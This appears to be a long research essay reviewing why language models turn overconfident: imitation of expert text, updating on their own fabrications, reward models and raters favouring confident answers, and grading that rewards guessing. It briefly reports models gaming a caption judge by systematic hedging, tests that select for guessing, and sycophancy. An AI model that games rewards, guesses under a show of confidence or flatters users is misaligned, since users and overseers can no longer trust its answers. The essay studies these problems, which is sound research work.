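The essay imagines a document by a Princeton physics professor who works on "Ultra-High-Density Quasiclassical Exotic Pseudoplasmas", a made-up field. The professor writes that the Neural Pseudospectral Method is the state of the art for simulating them. Even a reader who has never heard of the field or the method can conclude that the professor will keep treating it as the leading method, and won't say a page later that Wikipedia now lists a better one. The reader can also conclude that it probably is the leading method, because a specialist would know.

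During pretraining, a model constantly meets texts on subjects it knows only in part. It predicts their later tokens better if it treats the earlier statements as information, and it learns to do this within a single document, before any change to its parameters. This works because someone other than the model wrote the text, so the text can contain facts the model doesn't know.

That condition fails when the model generates text. Suppose it doesn't know the leading method and writes "Neural Pseudospectral Method" because some name has to come next. The name carries no information about physics, but at the next step the model receives it in the same form as a sentence by the professor. According to the essay, the model's own text does help when it writes down something it knows but would not otherwise have used, as when it works through a problem in steps.

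The essay argues that instruction tuning makes the problem worse, and compares it to the cruder technique of opening a prompt with "You are a highly capable expert". Training on tasks paired with good responses teaches the model that any request is followed by the work of someone who does that task well. This helps when the model has the relevant knowledge, but when it doesn't, it makes something up in the voice of a reliable source and then continues as though a reliable source had supplied it. An ideal expert also rarely writes anything confused, so imitating one gives the model few examples of noticing confusion and retracting a claim.

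The essay claims that all of this happens by default, if post-training gives no clear signal against it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already given the first of the two claims a mathematical form. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records that omit the prize's location learns that experts open each box half the time and always find the prize. As a prediction about experts, this is correct. But when the model picks a box itself, at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty. With $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $a$ for the box opened,

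$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \text{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On the left-hand side, the choice is evidence of what the chooser knew. The "do" on the right means the choice was made without that knowledge, so it is not evidence about the prize.

A small extension brings in the quality of the writer. Suppose that either method A or method B leads a field, and the model gives A a probability of 60%. A writer of reliability $r$ names the right method with probability $r$. By Bayes' rule, after reading "A" the model should hold

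$$P(\text{A leads} \mid \text{writer names A}) = \frac{0.6\,r}{0.6\,r + 0.4\,(1-r)}$$

If the model produced the name itself by imitating such a writer, the right figure is still 60%. The table shows what happens if it updates anyway.

| Reliability of the imitated writer | Confidence after writing "A" | Confidence after writing "B" | Average confidence | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
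| 50% (names one at random) | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 61% | 70% | 51% |
| 95% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 52% |

The model's average confidence equals the reliability of the writer it imitates, however little the model knows, while its accuracy barely changes. The two claims therefore multiply each other's effect. A model that imitates experts would become nearly certain of its own inventions, while one that imitates careless writers would learn little from them.

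The calculation assumes that the model does not distinguish its own text from other people's. A model could in principle learn this distinction from a chat template, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved identical answers between the user's and the assistant's turns.

### Training on the model's own output

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, applied the argument to language models. In their example, a model asked about a research paper guesses that the author is "Maxwell", then treats the name in its reply as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. They point out that a larger model, or more of the same data, would not help. The model predicts its training texts correctly, and the error arises only when it generates the text itself.

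Training a model on its own output, with the consequences shown, should help. This was tested on a toy problem, a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting for the first ten switches was the same in every game, while the setting for the last five was random and known only to the expert players. A small model trained on the experts' games learned to predict that the lock would open once a player had set the last five switches. It predicted the same when it played, although it was guessing those settings.

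The researchers then had the model play, relabelled each game as a failure if it missed the code, and trained it on those failures. Their measure of the gap between the model's forecast and its true chance of success fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The model found the code about as often as before, in 16.3% of games before the training and 17.1% after. As the theory predicts, the training reduced the model's overconfidence but didn't teach it the knowledge it lacked.

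This counts against the essay's grouping of instruction tuning with RLHF. Instruction tuning trains a model on text by others, while RLHF with PPO trains it on its own replies. Training on its own replies ought to reduce the problem, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason RLHF works. But much depends on whether the feedback reveals errors, as a padlock does by staying shut. A rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper may well approve of "Maxwell", and then the training contains no sign that the name was a guess.

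### What an annotator would have to know

The essay's second argument is that annotators writing training examples must find out whether the model can answer a question before they can write a correct "I don't know". They can't look this up in a reference book, as they can the facts they need for a good answer.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator writes the true answer | It practises stating what it knows | It practises stating things without grounds |
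| Annotator writes "I don't know" | It practises withholding what it knows | It practises admitting ignorance |

Even careful annotators who write only true answers therefore teach a model to assert some things it doesn't know, and this happens more with a model that knows less. This makes it risky to reuse examples with a weaker model. A much smaller model trained on GPT-3's answers in the Alpaca dataset will often learn to assert facts it doesn't know, which may have contributed to the way training on Alpaca damaged LLaMA-7B's calibration.

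According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk that one type of hallucination comes from "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its own uncertainty.

Developers can find out what a model knows about short factual questions, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to Google's base model PaLM 2-S with ten random sets of four solved examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if the right answer never appeared, and highly known if the most likely answer was right all ten times. Of their questions, 36% were unknown and 24% highly known, with the rest in between. A long reply would be much harder to label, because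 it contains many claims and some depend on others.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to mirror the responses given for unfamiliar examples in its training data, and that relabelling those examples could steer the model towards "I don't know". This supports the annotator argument fairly directly. The essay proposes a similar remedy, which is to train the bluffing expert first and then train it again on its own replies, encouraging caution wherever a reply was false or varied between samples.

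### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Gekhman and colleagues then tested a stronger claim, that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate about facts it had already learned. They varied the share of new facts in the fine-tuning set while keeping its size constant. PaLM 2-S learned new facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When training stopped early, after five to ten passes over the data, the model had learned few of the new facts, and removing them all from the data made almost no difference to its accuracy on test questions.

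Long training did the damage. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions whose answers it had known well, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple equation fitted the results across all the mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning the unknown half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The model also did better after training on facts it had got right some of the time (43.6%) than after training only on facts it had always got right (40.5%).

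Later work has changed the explanation for this result, which at first looked like good evidence that imitation teaches a model to make things up. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, to control what the model had seen. When one kind of fact, such as the major, was entirely new in fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on the majors it already knew fell by more than half. The harm was smaller when the data also included some known majors, even with the same number of new ones. The damaged models paid less attention to the person's name in the question, and training on a small number of known facts near the end largely repaired this.

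Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compare the imitation account with another explanation. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, unknown facts should do the same harm whether or not they resemble facts the model already has. If new facts overwrite similar old ones, the harm should depend on how similar they are. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo plus Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

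Training on a million new facts lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names in those facts resembled real ones and by at most 4 when they were codes. The model learned both kinds of facts completely. With ten thousand new facts, the loss rose with the names' similarity to real ones, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points across four levels. In the main experiment, penalizing the model for moving away from the output distribution of an earlier snapshot of itself cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

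So most of the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues measured probably comes from interference between similar facts. This is strong evidence against using the imitation account to explain that forgetting, but it barely weakens the annotator argument. Forgetting can produce false answers, but the annotator argument is about failing to admit ignorance, and every test question concerned a fact that the model had known before fine-tuning. A habit of answering without grounds would show up on questions whose answers the model had never known, and it might well have formed with random codes too.

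### Errors that build on errors

The essay predicts that a model will reason from claims it has made up. GPT-4's false factors for prime numbers are one example. In another from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It answered yes and named John P. Hale. When asked separately whether Hale had studied there, it answered that he had not and had gone to Bowdoin.

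Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which answers are given, without appealing to expertise. English speakers usually say yes or no before giving reasons, so on questions that need several steps, a model's first word is often a guess that the rest of the reply must fit. Adding "Let's think step by step" removed all the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on a puzzle about connecting flights. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures, the reasoning still contained a false claim that built on an earlier one. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference.

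These results only partly fit the essay's argument, which is about gaps in knowledge. GPT-4 had the relevant information about Hale, but an earlier "Yes" was enough to override it. The experiment also didn't include a base model, so it can't show that instruction tuning made the problem worse.

Chakrabarti tested more closely whether a model's confidence rises after a fabrication, using semantic entropy, which measures how far a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. In the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, semantic entropy averaged 0.255 for the first fabrication in a run and 0.167 for the fabrications that directly followed it. The three smaller models showed similar drops. The samples agreed more after the first false claim, as expected if the model treats that claim as settled. However, later claims may simply be easier to predict, so this evidence is only suggestive.

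Chakrabarti also tried to stop one fabrication from leading to another. The method ran a stronger model alongside the weaker one and, where the two disagreed sharply, steered the weaker model away from tokens on which the disagreement was unusually large or small. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Applying the method only between one fabrication and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. The method holds the average disagreement fixed so that it doesn't just copy the stronger model, but it still uses that model's probabilities, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

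Planting errors gives cleaner evidence because the researcher controls where they appear. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong options into the context of seven open models before they answered hard multiple-choice science questions. When the models then chose wrongly, more than 75% of their choices repeated an error already in the context. With four options and one planted error, picking a wrong option at random would repeat it a third of the time. The models also grew more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one. Because the planted errors were random, the repetition can't be explained just by the models already favouring those options. But errors in the user's turn had an effect as well as errors in the assistant's, which suggests a general tendency to favour whatever is already in the context.

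In a third design, errors made models less competent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached, asked them to keep a running total over many turns, and then rewrote the history to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. The models were making new mistakes, because each step counted as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This is also an inference from their own past output, but a different one from the essay's. Wrong sums are good evidence that the writer is careless, and the models continued as a careless writer would.

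An error can still influence a model that has rejected it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models faulty drafts for Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, and selected the runs in which a model had correctly judged the draft wrong. The new attempts still generally resembled the draft in structure. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did much worse than it did without a draft, whereas Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and could even do better. When a model follows a draft it has judged wrong, the cause cannot only be that it takes the draft as true, so plain copying must play some part.

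### Expertise, polish and belief in one's own competence

In the comments on the essay, one reader asked whether the argument needs an expert at all. High-quality text rarely contains corrections, because writers fix their mistakes before they publish. If post-training moves the model towards such text, the model will seldom correct itself, whoever the implied writer is. The commenter saw no reason why signs of prestige should strengthen the effect.

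The simpler version explains the absence of "I was wrong". It explains rising confidence less well, because a polished text by an amateur gives less reason to believe its claims than a polished one by a specialist. In the table above, reliability produces the effect, and polish matters only as a sign of reliability.

Another commenter doubted the professor, because someone who works on a method has a motive to promote it and an outsider can't easily check which method leads a field. The essay's author accepted this as a flaw in the example. It does little harm to the argument, because it amounts to lowering the writer's reliability. At 70% reliability, the model is still 19 points too confident on average.

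A third comment pointed to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In a published sample of its reasoning, o1 starts a sentence that needs the degree of a mathematical expression, then stops to work out the degree. This backtracking shows that writing one token at a time doesn't necessarily make a model reluctant to revise its answers. It is consistent with the essay's caveat about training signals, but it rules out any version of the argument in which this reluctance is inevitable.

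Few studies directly test the expert half of the essay's argument. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) assigned personas to Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3. The models were overconfident with expert personas and underconfident with lay personas, while their accuracy stayed about the same. So an expert persona can raise a model's stated confidence without adding knowledge. However, the prompts named the persona explicitly, and the essay's argument depends on instruction tuning having the same effect without such a prompt.

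In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues trained chat models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version of each model learned reactions written as if by someone who believes they are incapable, and another learned reactions to the same events written as if by someone who believes they are capable. Each version had 343 training replies. Only four of the "incapable" replies contained the phrase "I don't know", and only three of the 173 events involved knowing an answer or sitting an exam.

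The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and added "I don't know" as an option. They had predicted that belief in one's competence would matter most here. In five pairs of trained models, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more probability than the "capable" one. Other negative beliefs, such as being worthless or unlovable, had smaller effects, of at most 3.2 points in four of the pairs and up to 7.4 in the fifth.

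Knowledge did not explain the difference, because without the extra option the two versions' accuracy differed by only −1.8 to +2.2 points. On questions that both answered correctly, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the other version did. It was also 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer to a math problem was wrong. In three of four models, describing the belief in the prompt had the same effects on both tasks, so these effects do not depend on fine-tuning itself.

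This supports an assumption that the essay relies on but does not test, that a model's implied character affects whether it admits ignorance, regardless of what it knows. It does not establish the full argument, for three reasons. The main comparison is between two extremes, and it doesn't show that ordinary chat models are near the "capable" end. The "incapable" version withheld answers it had, so it had become more hesitant without becoming better at telling what it knew. And giving up after being told of a mistake is different from finding the mistake unprompted. Stated confidence did change, but it depended on how positive or negative the belief was in general, not on competence in particular.

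### Predictions that separate the accounts

The essay's argument and preference collapse imply that overconfidence should appear at different points in a reply. Preference training sharpens the probabilities of the first token, but a model can't update on its own text until it has written some. The MMLU results for base and chat models were read from the first answer letter, before the model had written anything, so the distribution-shift argument can't explain them, though the habit of sounding like an expert might. The distribution-shift argument applies to long replies, where confidence in related claims should rise after the model's first made-up claim. Calibration on answer letters doesn't measure whether that happens.

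The two explanations also differ on when in training the reluctance should appear. If imitation is the cause, models should already be reluctant to revise their answers after instruction tuning, before any rater has compared two replies. Reinforcement learning that exposes invented claims should then reduce the problem, as it did for the padlock. If raters' preferences are the cause, most of the reluctance should appear during RLHF and depend on which replies the reward model scores highly. Researchers can make this comparison with open models that have published checkpoints, provided that the test measures confidence both before and after a planted false claim.

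The accounts that remain could be told apart with a base model and a single false statement. The table gives what each predicts.

| Change to the context | The model treats the text as an expert's testimony | Polished text lacks corrections | The model copies what is in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the statement to a specialist instead of a beginner, in equally polished prose | Confidence in the statement rises | No change | No change |
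| Ask about a consequence that the text does not mention | The answer follows from the false statement | No prediction | The answer is mostly unaffected |
| Put the statement in a rough draft full of corrections, by the same specialist | Confidence falls only as far as the corrections make the writer look unreliable | Retractions become much more common | The false wording still tends to recur |

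The persona results support the first column on the first test, though they come from chat models and concern stated confidence. GPT-4's invented factors and senators support the same column on the second test, because they were new claims made to fit an earlier answer. *Contextual Drag* is evidence for copying. More than one of these mechanisms is probably at work, so it would be useful to measure their relative size.

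The annotator argument could be tested with two sets of fine-tuning examples that contain the same number of "I don't know" answers. One set would put these answers on questions that the model has failed in repeated sampling, and the other would put them on questions chosen at random. If the problem is that annotators can't see what the model knows, training on the first set should raise abstention mainly where the model would have been wrong, while training on the second should raise it everywhere. If both sets made the model more hesitant on all questions, as the "incapable" training did, better labels would not be enough.

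## Why human raters and reward models favour confident answers

If preference training makes chat models overconfident, there should be evidence of this at each stage of RLHF. Human raters should prefer confident replies to equally accurate cautious ones, reward models should score confident replies higher, and chat models should then produce more of them. Reward models are the easiest to test because researchers can use them to score any text.

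### How raters treat hedged and assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score model replies for overall quality and another group to mark ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less. A model trained on such scores could be penalised more for declining to answer than for making something up.

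The researchers then gave five models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
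| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking was the reverse of the researchers'. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but checking takes effort, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of replies. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 replies per instruction.

Across all replies, rated assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but good replies may simply sound more assertive. The cautious instruction produced the lowest quality scores, although it also changed the content of the replies. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model wrote that it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin, so a low score was partly fair. The error ratings are stronger evidence of bias, because whether a reply contains a factual error doesn't depend on its tone.

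In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in the preference data behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They searched four datasets, one of them synthetic, for expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure") and of certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). Raters disliked expressions of uncertainty, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. But they did not favour emphatic certainty, which was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

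The preference for confident wording is small and may be partly justified, since writers probably hedge more when they know less. But the sharpening that affects token probabilities can also magnify this preference. Suppose raters choose an unhedged reply over an equally good hedged one 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this exactly will score the unhedged reply about 0.2 points higher, because $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the unhedged reply by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. A model that used to hedge half of its replies would then hedge about 12%.

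A model can sound certain simply by not hedging. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the model's answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

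This trust may also help models persuade people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared advice from humans and language models to people taking a quiz, and found that the human advisers used hedging words about 40% more often. It suggests participants trusted the more confident style, though it did not test the effect of style separately.

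### What reward models learn

Zhou and colleagues also gave the OpenAssistant reward model questions about capital cities, paired with replies that stopped before the answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. By the standard formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a probability of more than 99% that the model prefers the plain one, a far stronger preference than any in the human data. One reason may be that the test isolated the hedge, whereas hedges in the training data were a small part of longer texts. Because the replies contained no answers, the scores are a poor guide to how the model would treat complete replies.

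A newer test used complete answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) starts from the order in which an unbiased reward model should rank four replies:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All the reward models it tested got the last step wrong, significantly favouring direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers then located the bias inside the models by comparing their internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. A correction based on that difference significantly reduced the bias in every model tested. It generally raised the scores of hedged answers, but by amounts that varied with the model's actual uncertainty.

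In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models score replies that state a numerical confidence. They used RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each reply, drawing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. A system prompt explained the scale. The table gives results for ArmoRM, a reward model used in PPO training, and for a Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score for each reply.

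| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferred reply twice: high confidence wins | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected reply twice: high confidence wins | 87% | 59% |
| Rejected reply beats preferred reply, no confidence given | 8% | 25% |
| Rejected reply with high confidence beats preferred reply with low confidence | 59% | 36% |

Rewarding confidence in a good reply is reasonable, but ArmoRM rewarded it almost as often in rejected replies. The confidence number also reversed many of its judgements, raising the share of prompts on which it scored the rejected reply higher from 8% to 59%.

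Leng and colleagues tested 15 reward models on high-confidence and low-confidence copies of rejected replies. All 15 favoured the high-confidence copy, giving it the higher score in 55% to 94% of cases. The system prompt contributed to this preference. Without it, 13 models still favoured high confidence, mostly by smaller margins, and the other two favoured low confidence. ArmoRM's rate fell from 87% to 53%, close to an even split.

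Two features of the test make the bias hard to interpret. First, a rejected reply need not be wrong. In the researchers' printed example, the rejected reply is a sensible but brief account of how to clean a car thoroughly, and it's not obvious that a confidence of 2 suits it better than 9. Second, as the researchers point out, the datasets used to train reward models rarely contain numerical confidence, so raters probably didn't teach this preference directly. A reward model may have extended a general dislike of doubt to numbers, or it may treat "Confidence: 9" as a good review of the reply. The second explanation would produce the same scores without any bias against hedged language. *One Bias After Another* avoids this problem by expressing doubt in words instead of numbers.

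### What chat models pick up

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had RLHF. When asked to indicate their certainty, the base and supervised versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. This is evidence against imitation as the main cause, since the reversal did not appear after supervised fine-tuning. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat versions had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

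The models' expressions of certainty and doubt were somewhat related to accuracy. Across nine chat models from three developers, answers to multiple-choice questions were right 53% of the time when the model expressed certainty and 32% of the time when it expressed doubt. But 47% of the answers given with certainty were still wrong.

Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 instead. They compared an SFT version of Llama 3 8B with a PPO version, and an SFT version of Tülu 2 7B with its DPO version. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the SFT models' ratings were spread over more of the scale. After PPO or DPO, most ratings were near the top.

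That shift did not always make calibration worse. The researchers trained their own PPO versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They write that ordinary PPO degraded calibration compared with SFT, but Llama's ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, which indicates better calibration. Mistral's ECE rose in 8 of 12, but never by more than 0.017.

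Results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, show how this can happen. When a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). With step-by-step answers, that gives about 98% for the SFT version of Llama and over 99% for the PPO version. Accuracy rose much more, from 55% to 74%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. Most of the overconfidence on these problems was therefore present before any preference training, which is consistent with the imitation account. Models seem to stop expressing doubt in words during RLHF, but high numerical confidence can appear earlier, so the two may have different causes.

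### Repairing the reward as a causal test

If a biased reward causes overconfidence, correcting only the reward should reduce that overconfidence. Leng and colleagues tried this in two ways, neither of which requires correct answers.

The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers took preference pairs from a dozen public datasets, mostly pairs with a large difference in quality where scores were available, and made a high-confidence copy ($h$) and a low-confidence copy ($l$) of each reply. They then trained an existing reward model $R$ further with the loss

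$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\big)$$

The first term falls as the preferred reply $y_c$ scores higher with high confidence than with low. The second falls as the rejected reply $y_r$ scores higher with low confidence than with high. In the reward model for Llama, the share of rejected replies that scored higher with high confidence fell from 94% to 38%. The share also fell for preferred replies, from 97% to 64%, which was an unwanted side effect. The model's accuracy in distinguishing preferred from rejected replies hardly changed (83% before and 82% after).

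The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during training. It removes the stated confidence from a reply, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares that with $\Delta r$, a running average of recent scores. The confidence then re-enters as a number $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1 and $w = 2$, the value used in the main experiments. A reply that scores 2 earns $2 + 2 \times 1 \times 0.4 = 2.8$ if the model stated a confidence of 9 out of 10, and 1.4 if it stated 2 out of 10. A reply that scores 0 earns −0.8 with a confidence of 9 and 0.6 with a confidence of 2.

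With $w = 2$, the formula simplifies to $r = \Delta r + 2s(\hat r - \Delta r)$, so confidence works like the stake in a bet. At zero confidence the model always receives the average reward, and at full confidence it doubles its distance from the average in either direction. To maximise this reward, it should state 10 whenever it expects to beat the average and 0 whenever it doesn't. A proper loss would make 7 the best number to state for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, but this formula doesn't. The formula also compares each reply's reward with the average, so the model could be rewarded for stating low confidence in a correct but dull reply.

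Both repairs add a request for the model's confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so the researchers also ran PPO on those prompts with the ordinary reward model as a control. The table gives ECE for Llama 3 8B using step-by-step answers, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.437 (54.8%) | 0.193 (71.0%) |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 0.257 (73.9%) | 0.177 (73.6%) |
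| PPO with requests, ordinary reward model | 0.255 (74.3%) | 0.265 (71.9%) |
| PPO-M | 0.191 (77.0%) | 0.156 (73.5%) |
| PPO-C | 0.155 (76.4%) | 0.117 (71.9%) |

On CommonsenseQA, letting the ordinary reward model score stated confidence raised the ECE from 0.177 to 0.265, and either repair brought it below 0.177. Adding the requests raised the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama and 6 of 12 for Mistral. Llama's three exceptions were on GSM8K and an object-counting task, where the model already claimed almost total confidence. Each repair gave a lower ECE than the control in all 24 comparisons across the two models.

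This is good evidence that a reward favouring high confidence can make a model state higher confidence, but weaker evidence about ordinary chat models, which may rarely have to state their confidence as a number during training.

On GSM8K, PPO-M cut ECE by 6.44 percentage points compared with the control and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. ECE here is roughly the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the rise in accuracy accounts for 2.73 points of the reduction. The other 3.7 come from a fall in average stated confidence from nearly 100% to about 96%, which is still far too high for a model that is right 77% of the time.

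The repairs lowered Llama's stated confidence but did little to show users which answers to doubt. On GSM8K, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 (chance) in the control to 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C. On CommonsenseQA, both repaired models stayed below the SFT model's 0.62.

A DPO version of PPO-M did better on this point. Leng and colleagues added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and used it to further train a Mistral model that had already been trained with DPO. As a control, they trained the same model on the same pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. On GSM8K with step-by-step answers, ECE was 0.418 before the extra training, 0.346 in the control, and 0.189 with the added terms. AUROC was 0.53 before, 0.60 in the control, and 0.72 with the added terms. The same method raised Llama's AUROC only from 0.55 to 0.61 and lowered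 its accuracy from 58% to 53%, although most of that drop also occurred in the control.

Improving calibration may lower general quality. Leng and colleagues found that raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 in PPO-C cut the expected calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046 when the model answered directly. But the model's score also fell from 8.03 to 7.87 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, and from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests. Using both repairs together was no better than using one.

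### Whether current products share the bias

The chat models in these training experiments had seven or eight billion parameters, and the reward models were open ones from 2024 or earlier. Larger models might learn a subtler relation between confidence and quality. Outsiders cannot check this for the leading products, because their reward models are not public. A company could easily check its own reward model by scoring correct and incorrect answers, each in direct and hedged wording.

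Replacing human raters with AI judges would not necessarily remove the preference for confident answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers that expressed confidence or doubt, with a larger penalty for doubt. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven open models scored answers to job interview questions, and all seven scored the hedged versions lower, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. One pair of answers differed mainly in whether it opened with "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" or "My greatest strength is problem-solving". Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest gap, so greater size did not remove the bias in this study. In an interview, though, a confident manner may be part of what the judge should assess.

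Other biases in preference data can make a model less firm. For example, preference training can produce sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's opinion.

Some rewards favour hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model can game this judge by hedging systematically, so the researchers had to add a penalty. The penalty allows each caption a number of hedging words, such as "possibly" and "appears", based on its length. Each extra one multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra cut it to 61%. Whether reinforcement learning discourages hedging therefore depends on how the reward treats uncertain claims.

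## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most widely used tests of language models give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a 1-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that this grading is why models still make things up after post-training. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they may be unintentionally selecting for guessing.

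Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. A model knows the answers to 600, and on the other 400 its best guess is right 20% of the time. Guessing on those adds 80 right answers and 320 wrong ones.

| Points lost for each error | Total if the model guesses | Total if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 680 | 600 |
| 1 | 360 | 600 |
| 3 | −280 | 600 |

With no penalty, the model that makes things up ranks higher. A penalty reverses the order, and its size determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If an error costs $L$ points, an answer earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average. This is above zero when

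$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$ puts the threshold at a chosen confidence $t$. Thresholds of 50%, 75%, and 90% need penalties of 1, 3, and 9, respectively. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.) Giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, because an answer then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when $p > t$.

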